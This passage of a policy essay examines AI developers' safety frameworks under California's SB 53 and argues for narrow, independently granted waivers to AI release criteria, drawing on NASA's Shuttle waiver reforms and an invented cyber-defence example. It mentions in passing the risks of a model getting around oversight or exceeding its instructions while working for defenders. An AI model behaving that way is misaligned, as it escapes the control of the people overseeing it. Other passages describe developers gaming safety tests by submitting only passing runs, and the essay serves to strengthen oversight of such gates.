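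Breaking the framework is more serious and carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher argues that this will hardly deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. The penalty still makes openly amending the framework safer for the developer than relying on a doubtful reading of the old text. In February, OpenAI could have amended the disputed passage before releasing GPT-5.3-Codex and then justified the change within the month. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, told Nolan that the alleged violation was "especially embarrassing" because the law requires so little.

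The law also makes reclassification harder. A developer must publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model by the day it deploys the model, so a delay like the 22 days for Gemini 2.5 Pro would now probably be illegal. The statute defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, which gives a company less discretion to decide that its model isn't one. Access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model doesn't count as deployment, but a developer would struggle to argue that this exception covers a public release with millions of users. Google released its Deep Think update after the law took effect, and whether the update needed a report depends on whether it was a substantial modification.

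Companies can also choose which document the law applies to. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with it. Gallagher describes the framework as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with levels of risk but no binding safeguards for them. If California treats only the compliance document as the framework, Anthropic can weaken the more detailed policy without a legal duty to justify the change.

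OpenAI also has two documents. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework with the law in mind, while the Preparedness Framework, according to OpenAI, includes practices beyond what the law requires. The governance framework covers models released outside the company. It covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that come from a model getting around oversight. The sentence about misalignment safeguards that caused the February dispute is in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI may have to publish a justification under SB 53 for rewriting that sentence only if the rewrite also counts as a material change to the governance framework.

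## When an AI release gate should allow waivers, and on what terms

If its rules allowed waivers, a developer could request one instead of reinterpreting or rewriting a rule just before a launch. The arguments for and against giving anyone the power to grant waivers are serious, but both are weaker than they first appear.

### The argument against waivers

The argument has three premises:

- An unsafe model could do catastrophic harm that nobody can undo.
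- The person who would grant the waiver has an interest in the release.
- Every model that needs a waiver has already failed a safety test.

On this view, nobody should be able to waive an AI gate's criteria.

The danger of irreversible harm is a good reason to forbid waivers of release criteria that guard against catastrophe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that older high-risk industries improved their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas a biological attack planned with AI might leave little opportunity to learn. The danger is a weaker reason to forbid waivers of the many criteria that concern smaller harms, especially when holding a model back could lead to deaths. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can also withdraw it within minutes, though it can't take back help the model has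 already given.

The people who grant waivers also have an interest in the release. According to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer the final decision on whether safeguards were sufficient. But people in that position also decide whether a model has passed. Without the power to waive, they could still treat an ambiguous result as a pass, and no exception would be recorded. Giving the waiver power to someone else would address the conflict of interest more directly.

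The chance that a waiver applicant is unsafe, given that it has already failed the test, depends on how common unsafe models are. In the earlier example, a tenth of all candidates were unsafe, and as a result two thirds of applicants were. If only one candidate in 100 were unsafe, the same test would leave 15% of applicants unsafe. Nobody knows the true share for AI models. Even if 15% of applicants were unsafe, and an unsafe release did 100 times as much harm as a safe one did good, waivers would do more good than harm only if the grantor approved safe applicants at more than 18 times the rate of unsafe ones, compared with four times in the example.

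### The argument for waivers

This argument also has three premises:

- Developers don't yet know how to write good safety criteria.
- Some releases help people defend themselves.
- When a rule has no lawful exceptions, people reinterpret it or drop it.

There is good evidence that the criteria are immature. Stelling and her colleagues scored 12 companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework, Anthropic's, scored 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without any way to measure them. (The scores measure what companies have written down, which may differ from what they do.)

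A waiver helps only if whoever grants it has better evidence than the test's designer, but the grantor may understand the risks no better than the designer did. Vague criteria don't create much need for waivers, because a developer can usually persuade itself that it has met them.

Defenders' needs are easier to foresee than this argument suggests. A developer that knows hospitals and electricity companies may want a model's help against hackers can write separate access rules for them in advance, as OpenAI did with Daybreak Blue. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a sample policy for an imaginary developer, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025). Before releasing a model that reaches the policy's threshold for carrying out damaging cyberattacks by itself, the developer must arrange to verify the identity of anyone who uses the model's advanced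 attack abilities. With rules like these, defenders would need a waiver only when the model they wanted had failed some other criterion.

The recent history of AI companies gives some support to the claim that people abandon rules that have no exceptions. Anthropic gave up its promise that it would pause regardless of what its rivals did, and OpenAI reinterpreted its rule on misalignment safeguards. But both companies' policies already contained a competitor clause. An exception keeps a developer from dropping or reinterpreting a rule only if it covers the developer's actual problem and is less trouble to use than changing the rule.

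On balance, an AI release gate should allow waivers, but only within narrow limits. Criteria that guard against catastrophe should not be waivable, and whoever grants a waiver should have no stake in the release and should have better evidence than the test provides. The same conditions should apply when a developer reinterprets a criterion after a model has failed it. Otherwise, strict conditions on waivers will encourage developers to reinterpret criteria instead.

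### NASA takes waivers away from the Shuttle programme

NASA has tried giving the power to grant waivers to someone who isn't responsible for the schedule. In February 2003 the Space Shuttle Columbia broke apart while returning to Earth, killing all seven people on board. It had launched with 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger, according to *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005). The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended an independent engineering authority "responsible for technical requirements and all waivers to them". Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said that "the programme should not be deciding its own margins", as Graham Warwick reported for FlightGlobal.

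NASA gave this authority to its chief engineer, who delegated it to individual experts called *warrant holders*. One was responsible for the Shuttle's propulsion. Warrant holders didn't report to a programme manager, and their funding came from a separate pool. On questions of crew safety they had as much authority as the manager, and headquarters settled disputes. Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) lists independence from programme management among the system's five principles.

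By the time the Shuttle was ready to fly again in 2005, NASA had cut the number of waivers from nearly 6,000 to about 500, according to Kelly, or about 300, according to *Backstop*, an article from the same period. Many of the cancelled waivers were duplicates or covered parts that no longer flew, so the drop doesn't measure how much safer the Shuttle had become, but it made the remaining risks easier to see. After an engine malfunction in 1999, an assessment team had warned that the number of waivers, and the way NASA approved them, hid accepted risks from the Shuttle's managers.

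The group that monitored NASA's reforms concluded that the agency had met the intent of the board's recommendations on management, according to SpaceRef, but seven of its members added a harsher assessment. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, wrote that critics had attacked the Shuttle programme so often for having too many waivers that it now preferred to "beat" the system. In February 2005 the external fuel tank team announced that it would list its open certification problems in a "Verification Limitations Document" so that it wouldn't need waivers for them. If a team records a shortfall under another name, an independent waiver grantor has no chance to refuse it.

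The separation of roles was also hard to maintain. In 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving the authority from the warrant holders to NASA's ordinary engineering departments, though it stayed outside the programme manager's chain of command. GAO's *NASA Human Space Exploration* (2017) found that in the division building NASA's new rocket and crew capsule, the officials who oversaw engineering and safety also had programme jobs managing costs and schedules. NASA defended the arrangement, but separated the engineering roles in 2018 and the safety roles in 2019.

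In February 2026 NASA's safety advisory panel named independence from cost and schedule pressure as one of four principles for this kind of authority, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026). The others were consistent standards, adequate resources and lasting support from leaders. Three months later, NASA (2026) announced that its associate administrator, one of its most senior officials, would also serve as chief engineer. The directorates that run missions now report directly to the administrator, so the chief engineer doesn't manage them. But an official that senior will probably feel some pressure to launch missions.

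The Shuttle's later safety record can't show whether the reform worked. The Shuttle flew 22 more times before retiring in 2011 and never lost another crew, but at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights, there was a 68% chance of 22 safe flights even if nothing had improved. NASA's experience is better evidence of what independence requires. Whoever grants waivers needs separate funding and a separate chain of command, and somebody has to check years later that both still exist. An AI developer that pays a waiver panel, chooses its members and can dismiss them would have none of this protection.

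### What else a waiver should require

An independent grantor can still be careless, or approve so many waivers that nobody tracks them. The other possible conditions address different failures, and the evidence for them varies widely.

**A written finding against a stated standard** makes it harder to lower the standard from one case to the next. Federal memorandum M-25-21 and the FAA's exemption rules both require one. The finding should also state every assumption behind the decision, so that others can check whether each still holds. NASA's written waiver for the Shuttle's booster joints left out a key assumption about the backup seal.

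Compensating measures, such as Zoox's remote assistants, are meant to reduce the risk that a waiver adds. They can also backfire, as NASA's stronger leak test probably did. Whoever grants the waiver should ask for evidence that the measure works and protects against the same danger as the missing safeguard.

**An expiry date** stops waivers from accumulating. Exemptions for cars without ordinary controls last two or three years. Without an expiry date, waivers can last much longer. Most of NASA's Shuttle waivers in force in 2003 dated back to a review after the Challenger accident. Expiry does little if renewal is automatic, as it nearly became in the Navy, so each renewal needs a new comparison with the original criterion.

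Publication gives both the grantor and the applicant something to lose. The best evidence is a single case, in which Boeing withdrew its anti-ice petition after public objections. A developer may have to withhold details that would help attackers, but it could nearly always publish the criterion, the score and the reason for the waiver.

**A cap on numbers** limits the damage when whoever grants waivers is lenient. Indiana's limit on waiver graduates may have helped raise the share of students who graduated without a waiver. But pressure to reduce the number of waivers can lead people to hide shortfalls, as the fuel-tank team at NASA shows. Capping the number of users each waiver covers, as NHTSA does with cars, avoids this problem because it limits the harm from each waiver without making anyone look better for reporting fewer waivers.

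**A burden on the applicant** discourages developers from skipping the work needed to pass and hoping for a waiver. The effort Indiana requires for a waiver seems to have had this effect at one school. A large AI developer would hardly notice a fee, but it would notice if it couldn't release its next model until the current one met the criterion it missed.

Criteria that nobody may waive protect against the worst errors, and they protect whoever grants waivers from pressure to make those errors. The EU's AI Act lets authorities postpone a system's formal assessment but not waive the Act's substantive requirements. There is little evidence on how well such limits hold in an emergency. A developer might break a criterion that can't be waived, so the list should be short enough that people will accept it even when compliance is difficult.

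**A review after the event** lets the grantor learn whether earlier waivers were mistakes. It should start automatically, because the officials responsible for a failure may be slow to call it one. In 2024 Boeing's Starliner spacecraft temporarily lost full control of its movement while carrying two astronauts to the International Space Station. The financial losses were about 100 times NASA's $2 million threshold for a Type A mishap, the most serious category. But NASA didn't classify it that way until February 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026). Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said advocacy for the programme had "exceeded reasonable bounds". The agency's safety panel has since recommended that it require timely mishap declarations, according to NASA. Reviewers should also examine waivers after which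 nothing went wrong, since a bad decision can turn out well by luck.

### Where exceptions fit in current AI proposals

Several proposals for AI oversight would change how a developer handles a failed criterion, even if they don't mention waivers. One is the *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. According to Stelling and her colleagues, the usual arguments are that the model can't cause the harm, that the safeguards would prevent it, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. A developer whose safeguards miss a required score could drop the safeguards argument and claim instead that the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous. This might be correct, but if the safety case succeeds, the developer has no reason to record an exception for the missed score. Every safety case should therefore list the criteria the model failed.

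Outside evaluators who work inside a company, as Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to allow, could learn of a failed test before managers decide how to describe it. They might have noticed a plan like the fuel-tank team's. But access to information doesn't let evaluators refuse a release, so a company that wanted them to decide whether to grant waivers would also have to give them that power.

Some audits can check only whether a developer followed its waiver procedure. According to Stelling and her colleagues, Anthropic committed to outside reviews about once a year, covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Such a reviewer could confirm that the right person had signed a waiver but couldn't object to the reasons for it. Seven of the 12 companies received no credit for internal audit.

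The standard Stelling and her colleagues use calls for a pause when a developer can't reach the required level of safeguards. METR's sample policy likewise lets development or release proceed only when the developer considers the risk acceptable. Under METR's wording, though, a developer could make an exception by deciding that a slightly larger risk is still acceptable. A formal waiver would at least separate whether the model met the criterion from whether to release it anyway.

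### A request from a government

Suppose a developer requires a model's safeguards to block 95% of expert attempts to get help with cyberattacks, and its newest model blocks 90%. The model is above the High threshold for cyber capability but below Critical. Hackers are breaking into hospitals through an unknown flaw in widely used software. A government cybersecurity agency asks for early access for 400 defenders, who want the model to find the flaw. (The case and its numbers are invented.)

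The following clause is an illustration and doesn't come from any developer's policy.

A waiver clause could let a model that has missed a safeguard criterion go to named users for up to 60 days if a waiver panel approves. Panel members could not own shares in the developer or depend on its executives for their pay or reappointment. The panel would have to find in writing that the users need the model to prevent a specific, serious harm, that no released model would do nearly as well, and that, with the extra safeguards the panel orders, the expected harm is no greater than from a public release of a model that just met the criterion. The panel could not waive criteria on mass-casualty weapons, model theft or monitoring, or any criterion for a model at the highest capability threshold. Within seven days, the developer would have to publish the criterion, the score, the finding and the number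 of users, but it could omit details that would help an attacker. A model could have at most two waivers, and the developer could not release a more capable model until this one met the criterion. Outside reviewers would have to examine every waiver within 90 days of its end. If the developer changed or reinterpreted a criterion after a model had missed it, releasing that model would still require a waiver.

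The panel can consider the request because the model is below the highest threshold and the criterion is one it may waive. The attacks on hospitals are a specific and serious harm. To find out whether the new model is necessary, the panel has the defenders try the best released model on similar flaws. If that model finds nearly as many as the new one, the panel must refuse the request.

The panel then estimates the harm. Suppose a public release would reach 10 million people, of whom one in 100,000 would attempt a serious attack within the 60 days. Safeguards that just met the criterion would stop 95 of those 100 attackers and let five through. The 400 defenders need a version with most of the blocks turned off, so anyone who stole one of their accounts would get the model's full help. If attackers stole 1% of the accounts, four would succeed. That is fewer than five, but a small error in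 the estimate would reverse the comparison. The panel therefore requires a physical security key for every account. If the keys cut thefts to one account in 1,000, the expected number of successful attackers falls to 0.4, and the panel can approve the waiver.

These safeguards don't stop the model from exceeding its instructions while it works for an honest defender. The panel would have to include that risk in its estimate too, and could require the defenders to run the model on an isolated copy of the hospital software.

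After 60 days, access ends unless the panel grants a second waiver on the same terms. Meanwhile, the developer can't release a more capable model until this one blocks 95% of attempts, so it has a reason to keep improving the safeguards after the emergency passes.

A determined developer could still abuse the clause in several ways.

| Abuse | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| The developer invites a friendly agency to make the request | Dated correspondence showing who first suggested it, and whether the agency approached other developers |
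| The list of "defenders" grows to include ordinary customers | Account numbers and samples of what the users did with the model |
| Staff rate the model just below the highest threshold to keep it eligible | Capability tests by outsiders before the panel meets |
| The panel approves nearly everything | Its approval rate, and a comparison of its estimates with what happened |
| The emergency is over but access continues | The date on which defenders fixed the flaw, compared with the last use of the model |

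The developer could also avoid the clause by never reporting a failure. It might test several versions of the safeguards, submit the one that scored 95%, and describe the other runs as practice. The panel, or an evaluator inside the company, could detect this from a complete log of test runs, but only if they could read the log without waiting for an application.
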